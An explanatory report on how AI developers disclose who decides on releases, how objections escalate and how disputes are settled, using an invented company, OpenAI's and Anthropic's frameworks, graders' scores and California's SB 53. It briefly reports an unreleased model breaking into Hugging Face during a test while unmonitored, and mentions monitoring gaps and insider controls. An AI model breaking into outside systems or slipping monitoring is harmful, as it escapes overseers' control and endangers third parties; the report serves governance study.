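# Public disclosure of how AI developers decide, escalate and settle internal disputes

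## What are decision rights, escalation paths and governance conflicts in an AI company?

Companies that build advanced AI models decide internally whether to train a model further, whether to let their own staff use it, and whether to release it to customers. Public disclosure of these decisions means publishing who has the authority to make them, how an employee's objection gets to someone who can act on it, and what happens when people inside the company disagree. Developers already publish a model's test results in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model, whereas governance disclosure describes the people who read those results and chose what to do about them.

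Outsiders know least about models used only inside the company, such as those that write code or help train a successor, because independent researchers can't probe them as they can models on sale. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and lists governance among the four kinds of information that developers should report, along with a model's capabilities, uses and safeguards.

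A *decision right* is the recognised authority to make, veto or reverse a particular decision. An *escalation path* is the route by which a concern or an unsettled decision passes to someone with more authority. A *governance conflict* is a disagreement inside an organisation about a decision, or about who has the right to make it, and it lasts until an authorised person settles it.

Organisations need decision rights, escalation paths and ways to settle conflicts because the people who know most about a problem often lack the authority to act on it. Jensen and Meckling argue in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure* that detailed knowledge is hard to pass on, so it is efficient to give a decision right to whoever already has the knowledge. But that person also has their own interests, so the organisation needs a control system as well. In an AI company, the person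 who knows most about a model's failure is likely to be the one who ran the test, and the person with the right to release the model probably works several levels higher up.

### An invented release

Tarn is an imaginary company that plans to release a model, T4, on a Tuesday in March. Tarn has a safety framework, a set of published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. One rule requires extra safeguards before release if a model can break into a simulated corporate network unaided in more than one attempt in ten. T4 succeeds in three attempts out of twenty.

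The evaluator who ran the test tells her manager in writing that the release should wait. He has doubts, because the simulated network may be less well defended than a real one and twenty attempts is not many, but he forwards her objection to the safety committee, a group of senior staff who review the evidence before each release. So far the escalation path has worked. The committee agrees with the evaluator and advises a six-week delay, long enough to build and test a filter. The chief executive reads the advice and rejects it. She releases T4 on the Tuesday because a competitor is about to launch, and she thinks that the test overstates the danger and that the filter can be added later.

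Her choice is a *release decision*, which is any choice to deploy, delay, restrict or withhold a model. It is also an *override*, which is a decision by a higher authority against the recommendation of an advisory or safety body. The committee's chair now writes to the board of directors, which can reverse the chief executive's decision and withdraw the model, and which next meets in three weeks.

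Tarn now has two governance conflicts. The first is over whether T4 was safe enough to release. The chief executive had the authority to decide that and did, so the matter is settled unless the board reopens it. The second is over whether, once T4 had crossed the threshold, she was entitled to release it without the safeguards that the rule requires. The framework has no clause on waivers, and only the board can answer that question. Until it does, the conflict is unresolved, and customers already have the model.

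The story turns on five different rights:

| Right | What the holder may do | Who holds it at Tarn |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Give a view that the decision-maker may reject | Safety committee; less formally, the evaluator |
| Decide | Make the choice | Chief executive |
| Veto | Stop the choice before it takes effect | Nobody |
| Reverse | Undo the choice afterwards | Board |
| Be informed | Learn of the choice and the reasons for it | Board and safety committee |

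Tarn's safety committee can't stop a release, though outsiders who hear that a company "has a safety committee" may well assume that it can. RAPID, a scheme the consultancy Bain & Company uses to help managers assign roles in decisions, separates commenting from blocking: people with "input" can comment on a proposal but can't block it, people who must "agree" have to sign off before it moves, and one person decides. Bain is mostly interested in speed. Its partners write that at a division of Intel, some product managers with only an input role kept second-guessing the person who decided, until the general manager insisted on the roles and things went faster. Some second-guessing may be worth the delay when the decision is about safety.

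A right to reverse is weaker than a veto when harm comes quickly or the release is hard to undo. If Tarn had put T4's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) online for anyone to download, a reversal by the board three weeks later would have changed very little. The right to reverse also depends on the right to be informed, because directors can't undo an override they never hear about.

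### Authority on paper and in practice

Economists draw two further distinctions that help in reading a company's account of itself. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) divide a decision into four steps: proposing it (initiation), approving it (ratification), carrying it out (implementation), and checking the performance of those involved and rewarding them accordingly (monitoring). They call initiation and implementation "decision management", and ratification and monitoring "decision control". They hypothesise that organisations whose managers don't bear most of the financial consequences of their own decisions survive partly because they keep management and control apart. If Tarn's chief executive was herself pushing for the March launch, she both proposed and approved the release, which leaves the board as the only separate control.

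Fama and Jensen are concerned with protecting investors' money. But the harm from a bad release may fall on people who own no shares in the company, and a separation of powers that protects shareholders well enough could leave those people exposed.

The other distinction comes from Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. Formal authority is the right to decide; real authority is effective control over the decision. Their model has a superior, who holds the formal right, and a subordinate, who recommends a project. Each may or may not manage to learn what the available projects are worth. Write *E* for the probability that the superior finds out and *e* for the probability that the subordinate does. An informed superior picks whatever she prefers. An uninformed superior does best to accept an informed subordinate's recommendation, because choosing blind could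 be worse and the two sides' interests overlap at least somewhat. So the subordinate in effect makes the decision with probability

(1 − *E*) × *e*.

As an illustration, if the superior is informed one time in five (*E* = 0.2) and the subordinate nine times in ten, the subordinate controls 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the decisions without holding the right to make any of them. Overload and urgency both lower *E*. A board that meets four times a year and first hears of a release the night before has the formal right to stop it but little real authority over it.

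In the model, a subordinate whose goals differ enough from a superior's may pass on less information when the superior holds the formal right to decide, for fear of what the superior will do with it. A staff handbook can therefore set out an escalation path that employees rarely use.

### Rules, records and open disputes

Tarn could publish three quite different things about all this.

An AI company could publish its *rules on paper*, for example that the safety committee advises, the chief executive decides, and the board may reverse the decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) records that OpenAI already discloses rules of this kind. OpenAI's framework states that an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee provides oversight.

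It could publish the *record of a particular decision*. For T4, that would be a short document giving the test result, the committee's advice to wait six weeks, and when and why the chief executive rejected that advice.

Or it could publish the *state of a dispute*: the committee has appealed to the board, the board will consider the appeal on a given date, and T4 remains on general release in the meantime.

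Heald, in *Varieties of Transparency* (2006), distinguishes transparency about events from transparency about processes, and retrospective transparency from real-time transparency. Tarn's options fit these distinctions fairly well. Rules describe a process, a decision record describes a past event, and reporting the state of a dispute is real-time disclosure, made while the outcome is still undecided.

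Rules are the easiest of the three to publish, but alone they leave out most of what an outsider would want to know. Two companies could have identical rules even if one chief executive had followed her committee's advice on all of the last ten releases and the other had rejected it on all ten. Outsiders couldn't tell the companies apart from the rules, which allocate formal authority but don't show who has real authority. Decision records would show the difference, and even a yearly count of overrides would help a lot without naming anyone. An open dispute is the most sensitive thing to publish, because the company would expose its disagreement before knowing how it ends. But it is also the only one of the three that reaches outsiders while they could still affect the result.

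Proposals for disclosure so far lean towards rules. The governance items in Charnock and colleagues' table of example disclosures include prohibited uses of in-house models, policies for staff, channels for reporting incidents, who has access, and how often the company reviews its practices. The table has no item for who approved a given deployment or whether anyone objected. They suggest that developers report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change in how they use their internal models, because a report tied to product releases can miss work that never leads to a product. This schedule would also be useful for disclosing disputes, since a dispute over in-house use may not be connected to any product release.

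### Accountable to whom?

Publishing any of this would not by itself make Tarn accountable to anyone. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, the person or body that receives the account. The actor must have a formal or informal obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum must be able to ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor must face the possibility of consequences. Under this definition, consequences need not follow every time, can be as informal as bad publicity, and can come from someone other than the forum. For example, an ombudsman can expose a failing and leave it to parliament to act.

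On this definition, transparency provides information that accountability needs, but it is not itself accountability. When Tarn posts its safety framework online, it addresses nobody in particular, and no reader has a right to a reply. The chief executive's relation to her board, by contrast, meets every condition, because the directors can summon her, ask why she rejected the advice, disapprove, and dismiss her. But this all happens in private. The argument about public disclosure is largely about which forums outside the company should be able to do something similar.

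A regulator comes closest, provided that the law gives it the power to demand documents and penalise a bad answer. Investors can question directors, vote on their appointment, or sell their shares. But Aghion and Tirole note that shareholders hold formal authority over only a few matters, such as mergers, and have limited control over their boards. Investors will also mostly ask about money, so they might not mind an override that endangered outsiders at no cost to the company. Employees are best placed to notice a misleading account, and they can resign or take their concerns outside, but they work for the executives they would be judging. The general public has the weakest position of the four. Bovens doubts that reporting to the public at large always amounts to accountability, because there is often no clearly defined body to report to and no power to judge or punish. In practice the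 public probably depends on a journalist to read the record and then on a legislator or regulator to take it up.

These forums want different information and apply different standards, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. The reverse difficulty, the problem of many hands, is that outsiders can seldom work out who contributed what. Perhaps the chief executive answers for T4, but the manager attached his doubts to the evaluator's objection, and the board arranged to meet three weeks too late. Bovens lists four ways for a forum to proceed. It can treat the organisation as a single actor, call the person at the top to account, hold every member responsible for the whole, or judge each individual by what he or she did. He thinks the last is morally the most adequate, and it is the one that requires a decision record. An outsider who has only the rules can blame Tarn or its chief executive,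 but can't get much further.

Bovens, writing about public institutions in the European Union, gives three purposes for accountability: popular control of those in office, a check on concentrated power, and learning. Popular control applies awkwardly to a private company, because no voter delegated anything to Tarn's chief executive, but the other two purposes apply much better.

### The case for publication and the case against

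Supporters of publication argue that regulators and researchers can't ask good questions about a decision if they don't know who made it or what advice that person rejected. They expect people to take more care over decisions that others will read about. Outsiders can also check later claims against a published record, and other developers can learn from it what worked and what didn't.

The most serious objection is that disclosure could make people less candid. If the evaluator expects her memo to become public, she may soften it or never write it, and a company that must publish unfavourable findings has a reason not to look for them. Detailed accounts of who guards what could also help an attacker or reveal plans to a competitor. Bovens warns that too much scrutiny can turn an organisation into a rule-obsessed bureaucracy. Charnock and colleagues worry that a developer could point to a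 rival's weaker governance as proof that its own is good enough.

They think that developers can manage most of the risks by giving the public a summary and showing regulators and auditors the detail in confidence (*tiered disclosure*). That does little to answer the objection that published accounts are hard to check. Tarn could report that its committee raised no concerns about T4, and a reader with no access to the committee couldn't tell whether that was true. Charnock and colleagues concede this but believe that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a false statement stays on file and regulators can confront the company with it later. This is plausible as long as somebody outside the company eventually sees the committee's advice.

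## What do AI developers publish about who decides?

Most of what AI developers publish about decision rights is in their safety frameworks. Twelve companies published one after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. The frameworks mostly cover which capabilities would be dangerous, how to test for them and what protection each one requires. The passages on who decides tend to be short, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by SaferAI, found it unclear at many companies who makes the final decision or who could block a release. OpenAI assigns these roles one by one.

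### How a release decision passes through OpenAI

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, covers three kinds of severe risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that improve themselves. Appendix B describes how the company decides.

Before a release that falls under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on what the model can do and how well its safeguards work. The group judges how much risk remains with the safeguards in place and recommends what to do next, giving its reasons. The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which the appendix defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. That person makes all final decisions, including whether to release the model and how much of the remaining risk to accept.

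So the group advises and has no veto. OpenAI is unusually direct about this. Leadership can decide without the group's participation, and the appendix says that the group can't "filibuster", or block a decision by dragging out its review. Leadership also appoints the group's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs.

The person who receives the advice therefore also picks the advisers and can replace them within a year. The advice can still be useful, because a chief executive who wants to know how dangerous a model is has good reason to choose people who will tell her. But an adviser who hopes for another term may hesitate to oppose a launch that she obviously wants.

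If OpenAI's rules applied to Tarn's model T4, the chief executive could probably release it without breaking any of them. OpenAI requires that a model with "High" capability (enough to significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm) have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" that risk before release. This resembles the rule that Tarn's chief executive may have broken, but at OpenAI the chief executive also has the final decision on whether safeguards are sufficient, because accepting the remaining risk is part of her job under Appendix B. She could reject the group's advice, conclude that the existing safeguards were good enough, and release the model. An outsider who objected would have to show that her conclusion was unreasonable, which is much harder than pointing to a threshold and a missing filter.

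### Does the Safety and Security Committee approve releases?

Appendix B gives OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee "visibility into processes" and lets it review decisions and require reports and information from leadership. The board holds the power to reverse a decision or impose a different course. Appendix B does not require the committee's approval before a release, although some press accounts say the committee has the final say.

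| Right | Who holds it under Appendix B |
|---|---|
| Advise | Safety Advisory Group |
| Decide | Chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates |
| Veto | Nobody named |
| Reverse | Board of directors |
| Be informed | Safety and Security Committee, which can also demand reports; employees, on request |

The confusion may come from the word "approved". In an earlier update on its safety practices, OpenAI said the committee would approve an integrated framework with success criteria for model launches. Approving those criteria is different from approving each launch, but the two are easy to confuse. In a report on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee "performs oversight of major model releases", which could describe reviewing decisions or a stronger role.

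The committee could still hold more power than the appendix gives it. A board can delegate authority to a committee in a charter or resolution, and a company can accept further conditions in an agreement with a regulator. Any authority to hold back a release would have to come from such a document, because the framework itself only lets the committee review decisions and the board reverse them.

Both powers depend on the directors finding out in time. OpenAI's original 2023 plan, quoted in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, had the Safety Advisory Group send its reports "concurrently to Leadership and the Board of Directors". Under Appendix B, the group makes its recommendations to leadership, and the committee can ask for what it needs. OpenAI may well still send the reports to both, but the written rule is now weaker, because directors can only ask if they know there is something to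 ask about. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the change shifts real authority towards management. Appendix B also does not require leadership to tell the board when it rejects the group's advice.

OpenAI employees may request a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, subject to limits for highly sensitive information. They could spot an override by comparing the summary with what the company then does.

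The public gets less. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results in each risk area, its reasoning for the decision to deploy, and any other decisive context. It may redact or summarise this information. The promise leaves OpenAI free to decide whether a rejected recommendation to wait six weeks, for example, counts as part of its reasoning.

OpenAI commits to announcing a governance decision in one situation. If it confirms that another developer has released a highly capable system and that this has changed the risks, it may adjust the safeguards it requires of its own models. It must then announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Outsiders would learn from the announcement that OpenAI had changed its own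 requirements, which is more than most of these documents offer.

### OpenAI's second framework

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document that explains how the company's practices meet new AI laws in California and the European Union. It adds that OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the Californian law and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the European code of practice. The board of directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversees the risks for EU purposes. For details of how the company decides on deployment, the reader has to go back to Appendix B.

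A second board now has an oversight role, but the document doesn't say whether the Irish directors could stop or reverse a release in Europe. It is also vague about models that stay inside the company. If the remaining risk is acceptable, a model "may be approved for continued development and internal use", but the sentence doesn't specify who approves it. That omission matters because outsiders know least about these models.

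OpenAI handles changes to its two frameworks differently. Seven officers or groups may propose changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, among them the Safety Advisory Group, the general counsel and the Head of Preparedness. The legal department runs the process. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and to the Irish board "for oversight", and OpenAI promises to publish them with a justification within 30 days. The passage is headed "Update and approval process" but assigns no one to approve changes. For the *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, which then follows the usual route to the chief executive. The chief executive, whom the framework constrains, can therefore also rewrite it unless the board steps in.

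That power has become important. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI had concluded that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level for cyber capability, and one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI had said that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI placed Astra at that level in *Path to Astra*. To check whether OpenAI met its expectation, which is weaker than a promise, readers need the dates of both the revised framework and Astra's designation as Critical.

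### How Anthropic changed its pledge to pause

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risk below acceptable levels. If a model needed protection that didn't exist yet, Anthropic had to stop work on the model until the protection was ready, whatever competitors did.

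Version 3.0 replaced that pledge on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite partly as a way to make its decision-making more transparent and accountable. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, explains the new approach. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it will argue for the industry-wide recommendations and try to set an example, but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

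Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem, since the danger to the world depends on all the leading developers together. If one pauses to build safeguards and the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

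A table that sets the company's plans beside its recommendations shows the practical difference. One row covers AI that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost, or that doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic thinks that any developer at that point should be able to make a strong argument that even a malicious insider with full access couldn't use the system to help cause a catastrophe. This would probably require controls on every employee, "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic's own plans are ambitious security research, central logs of all critical development work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, better internal attempts to break its safeguards, and reports reviewed by outside experts. These plans are substantial, but Anthropic doesn't commit to stopping if it carries them all out and still can't make the argument it recommends.

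One of Anthropic's firmer commitments is that it says it will maintain or improve its existing protections against people who want help with chemical or biological weapons. It also says it will aim to keep to the industry-wide recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but outsiders can't tell from this when it will do so.

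Two new kinds of document from Anthropic fill part of the gap. In a Frontier Safety Roadmap, the company sets public goals that it calls "not hard commitments" but promises to grade itself against. In Risk Reports, it assesses the danger from its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risk.

Anthropic's old pledge gave outsiders trying to hold the company to account something to test: had it trained or released a dangerous model without adequate protection? The test was imprecise because Anthropic also decided which risks were "acceptable", though a flagrant breach would still have been recognisable. SaferAI scored all twelve of the companies it studied below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. A Risk Report probably contains far more information, and an expert can find flaws in its argument, but it is hard to catch a company breaking a promise to explain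 itself.

Critics of Anthropic's change perhaps underrate the argument that a pledge a company would abandon under pressure protects nobody, and that it is better to learn this from a policy document than on the day of a release. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, recommends that Anthropic reverse the change. Its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". They found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, and that some of the companies had made their promises conditional on what competitors do.

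Anthropic's chief executive still argues that restraint matters. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. The 2026 policy leaves that decision to the company's judgement at the time, so any requirement would have to come from outside the company.

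### Who decides at Anthropic

SaferAI gave Anthropic the highest score of the twelve companies for having an executive risk officer, a senior manager whose job is dedicated to risk. Under the policy in force during 2025, this Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decided on deployments together, and they informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect a majority of its board.

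The trust's role has since grown. According to Anthropic's update page for the policy (2026), version 3.2 of April 2026 lets the trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. It also requires Anthropic to brief the trust regularly. These changes strengthen the right to be informed, one of Tarn's five rights. The approval power is valuable because a company that chooses who checks its reasoning can choose someone lenient. But none of the changes on the page gives the trust a veto over a release or the right to reverse one. If the trustees thought a release was reckless, they would probably have the most influence through the directors they elect.

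Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the review before a model's internal deployment and another on changes to governance since the previous report. OpenAI's frameworks contain less about the internal deployment stage.

### What a change log lets an outsider detect

A company can revise the commitments in its safety framework, and a reader who sees only the current version can't tell whether a rule has just been tightened or loosened. In its study, SaferAI says of several companies that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weakening without a log of changes and the reasons for each.

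Anthropic's log is detailed enough to show what a good one can do. It lists every version of the policy since September 2023, and for several of them it offers a redline, a copy that marks each altered word. Among the things that a patient reader can find there:

- In October 2024 Anthropic admitted a handful of lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, for example, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that none of this made its models meaningfully less safe. The new version also lengthened the interval between tests to six months, which Anthropic said would avoid rushed work.
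- In May 2025 it changed a footnote about its security standard. The standard had left out only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. After the change it left out sophisticated insiders in general, as well as any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called this a minor revision.
- On 10 February 2026 it reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. Version 3.0 arrived two weeks later and replaced the policy that contained the threshold.

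None of these entries proves bad faith. Six months may be a better interval than three, and Anthropic gives a different reason for the February rewrite. But with the dates in order, an outsider can check whether a rule changed shortly before a model would have had to meet it, and can ask the company why. The footnote is perhaps the best example, because it determines whether the standard covers a skilled employee who sets out to steal a model, and few people would have noticed it without a log.

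Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* similarly archives each former goal in its original wording. In February 2026, for instance, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) by 1 January 2027. The method had to do at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward scheme combined. Anthropic marked the goal as completed on 6 October 2026 and took it off the Roadmap on 19 October. Readers can check what Anthropic claims to have done against what it originally promised, although Anthropic judged the result itself.

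Anthropic's log includes redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for the biggest change, version 3.0, which the company calls a comprehensive rewrite. A redline of a complete rewrite might be unreadable, but without one, anyone who wants to know exactly what was removed in February 2026 has to compare the two versions or rely on the company's explanation.

A change log also reflects what its author thinks is worth mentioning. OpenAI attached one with twelve entries to version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework*, and some are quite candid. In one, OpenAI says it will handle the risk of persuasion outside the framework, and in another that it is giving less priority to safety drills. In the entry on governance, OpenAI says that the new version clarifies the process, and it describes the Safety Advisory Group's role. It doesn't mention the earlier plan to send the group's reports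 to the board at the same time as to leadership, which a reader would have to find in the 2023 text.

Both companies' logs are useful for tracking the written rules over time, but neither log records who approved a change or whether anyone inside the company argued against it.

### What the graders found

Two organisations have scored the frameworks in a way that allows comparison. In a study published in December 2025, SaferAI scored each of the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each of the 780 judgements, it published the score, the passage it relied on, its reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company that disagrees can find the exact judgement it disputes.

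The scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. SaferAI also calculated that a company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. On governance, which includes who decides and who checks, such a company would score 75% against a median of 20%, the widest gap of any area. SaferAI suggests that this may be because companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas much of the science of measuring AI risk doesn't exist yet. If that is right, developers have little excuse for leaving their decision-makers unnamed, since writing down who can stop a release requires no new research.

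The companies scored especially low on independent oversight. The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75%, and Microsoft, Cohere and G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Many companies also qualify their most important actions, including a pause in development, with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". The researchers objected to these phrases, which don't commit a company to act.

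For its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using public documents and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. Seven experts then graded the companies from A+ to F in six areas. The institute published the average grades but kept each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

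Anthropic again came first, with a C+ overall. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C and Meta a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The table below shows the grades in the two areas most relevant to decision rights, alongside what the documents and the graders' findings show about each company's decision-making chain. The descriptions of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI come from the Future of Life Institute. The description of Microsoft, which the institute didn't grade, comes from SaferAI's study.

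| Developer | What is on record | What remains open | Grade for framework | Grade for governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff group advises, chief executive or delegate decides, board may reverse | Whether the board hears of every override | C+ | C |
| Anthropic | Dedicated risk officer; trust can request outside reviews and approves the reviewers | Whether the trust could stop a release directly | B- | B |
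| Google DeepMind | Framework now covers internal deployment | Which body could halt a deployment against the executives' wishes | C | C- |
| Meta | Framework describes how the company identifies and models risks | Who audits whether the company follows it | C- | D+ |
| xAI | Framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities | What happens to a deployment once a model crosses one | D | F |
| Microsoft | Framework mentions a role close to that of a risk officer | What that person does | Not graded | Not graded |

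The institute couldn't identify a safety committee at Google DeepMind with the power to stop a deployment that executives wanted. It asked the company to establish clear decision-making authority, appoint an executive risk officer and submit to independent audits. Since Google DeepMind belongs to Google, a reader would also want to know whether the laboratory or its parent makes the final decision.

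xAI has a more basic problem. According to the institute, no procedure connects the crossing of a threshold to a decision about deployment, so the thresholds don't bind anyone. If Tarn had worked like this, the evaluator's result of three successes in twenty attempts would have been an interesting number and nothing more. There would have been no override to argue about, because no rule would have required anyone to give advice in the first place.

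The institute recommended that OpenAI remove leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group, which would turn the group's right to advise into a veto. People who have studied the evidence could then stop a launch driven by commercial pressure. But the change might have less effect than it seems, because leadership appoints the group every year, and a chief executive who ran into a veto could wait and choose more agreeable members. The veto would be more effective if the board appointed them. OpenAI's rule against a filibuster also has a purpose. Without a deadline, a group with a veto could block a release by never finishing its review, and the same delay could hold up an urgent safety fix.

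A more modest reform would leave the decision with the chief executive but require her to report each override to the board, with reasons, before the model is released. This would take very little of the company's time and give the board the notice that Appendix B doesn't guarantee. This reform is compatible with the institute's proposal, and the choice between them depends on how far one trusts the board to act on what it learns.

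### How the documents have changed since

Each grade applies only to the version reviewed. Anthropic received its 34% before its February 2026 rewrite, so the score reflects the old pledge to pause and doesn't cover Risk Reports, the Roadmap or the trust's power over outside reviewers. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* five months after SaferAI's study. The Future of Life Institute found that by June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. It thought the frameworks still sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision authority.

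The index also went out of date quickly. Anthropic released version 3.4 of its policy five weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence, and OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. The recommendation about overrides therefore applies to a document that OpenAI has said no longer fits the systems it is building. These grades are best quoted with their date.

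### What a grade can't tell an outsider

SaferAI scored companies on their documented commitments. It acknowledges that these may not reflect what companies actually do, and that it assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company could raise its score by adding a paragraph about a risk officer whose advice is ignored. Another might routinely stop launches when evaluators are worried, but get no credit for it because the practice is informal and unwritten.

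The Future of Life Institute looks at some conduct, such as safety incidents, the tests companies have run and how they have treated whistleblowers. But for who decides, it too relies on public documents and companies' own answers to a questionnaire. Neither grader had the files on individual releases, so neither could count how often a chief executive had rejected advice or determine whether a board had ever reversed a decision.

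Events at OpenAI in July 2026 show how large that gap can be. The index, published that month, ranked the company first for risk assessment because of its broad tests and its work with outside evaluators. One of OpenAI's models also broke into Hugging Face that July. Constantin reports that OpenAI wasn't running its monitoring on that model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. The institute may still have been right about the tests, but its evidence couldn't show internal decisions such as which models to monitor.

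Outsiders can't even be sure that the people named in a framework are still in place. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists a Head of Preparedness among those who may propose changes to the rules, but it was published in May, so it can't show whether the team was disbanded in July.

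## What does AI law require them to publish, and who checks it?

Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents. California became the first American state to give them legal force when it enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. New York and Illinois have since passed laws based on it, and the European Union has a code of practice that covers much of the same ground. All four address developers' internal governance. The American laws mostly require written rules, while the European code also calls on developers to explain how they reached particular decisions.

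### A framework the company has to follow

SB 53 applies in full to any company that has trained or started training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and whose group took in over $500 million in the previous year. The company must publish a safety framework on its website and comply with it. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, lists ten subjects that the framework must address. They include how the company reviews test results and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively in-house, the internal governance that makes sure the company follows its own procedures, and the risk from models that only its staff use.

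SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" internal governance, which it could probably do in a paragraph about a committee that meets before launches. It wouldn't have to say who decides, who can veto or where an objection goes. OpenAI's Appendix B has gaps, but it contains more than SB 53 seems to require. No official has to approve a framework before the company adopts it.

The stronger part of SB 53 is the duty to comply, under which a company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. At Tarn, the imaginary company, the chief executive released T4 without the extra safeguards that the framework's numerical threshold required. The state could sue over that release, so Tarn's board would no longer be alone in judging whether she was entitled to make it.

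Unfortunately, the same duty also gives developers a reason to write vague rules. If Tarn adopts a rule like OpenAI's, which leaves the chief executive to judge whether safeguards are sufficient, the identical release complies. A lawyer advising a developer after SB 53 might well recommend fewer numbers and more discretion, though outsiders need the reverse. It is hard to tell how often the law has had this effect, because developers also had competitive reasons to loosen their promises.

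SB 53 lets a company weaken its framework whenever it likes. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change, so OpenAI's promise in its *Frontier Governance Framework* to do this restates a legal duty. A company could perhaps loosen a rule, release a model under the looser rule and publish the change three weeks later, though a court might hold it to the version that was on its website at the time.

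SB 53 also requires a transparency report with each new model. A large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its framework. It can put all this in a system card. Of everything SB 53 makes public, this report comes closest to a decision record, but it doesn't have to show how the developer reached its decision. Tarn, for example, would have to summarise the result of the network test, but wouldn't have to mention that the safety committee advised a six-week delay, that the chief executive refused, or that the committee's chair had appealed to the board.

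### Models that stay inside the company

A company must publish the transparency report when it "deploys" a model, which SB 53 defines as making the model available to a third party. A company that gives a model only to its own staff could therefore use it for a year to write code and train a successor without publishing a report on it.

SB 53 covers these models separately. Every three months, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Charnock and colleagues proposed almost the same interval, 90 days. A developer can choose another "reasonable" schedule if it informs the office in writing. The office must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to see them. The summaries are also exempt from the state's public records law, so a journalist can't use that law to obtain them.

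An earlier version of California's bill included risk assessments for internal models in its public disclosure requirements, but an amendment removed them, according to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature. The Act's stated reason for keeping such documents secret is that they may contain information that could threaten public safety. That reason is persuasive for a description of how a model gets past its monitors, but much less so for the job title of whoever approved the model's use, which the state could have required companies to publish separately.

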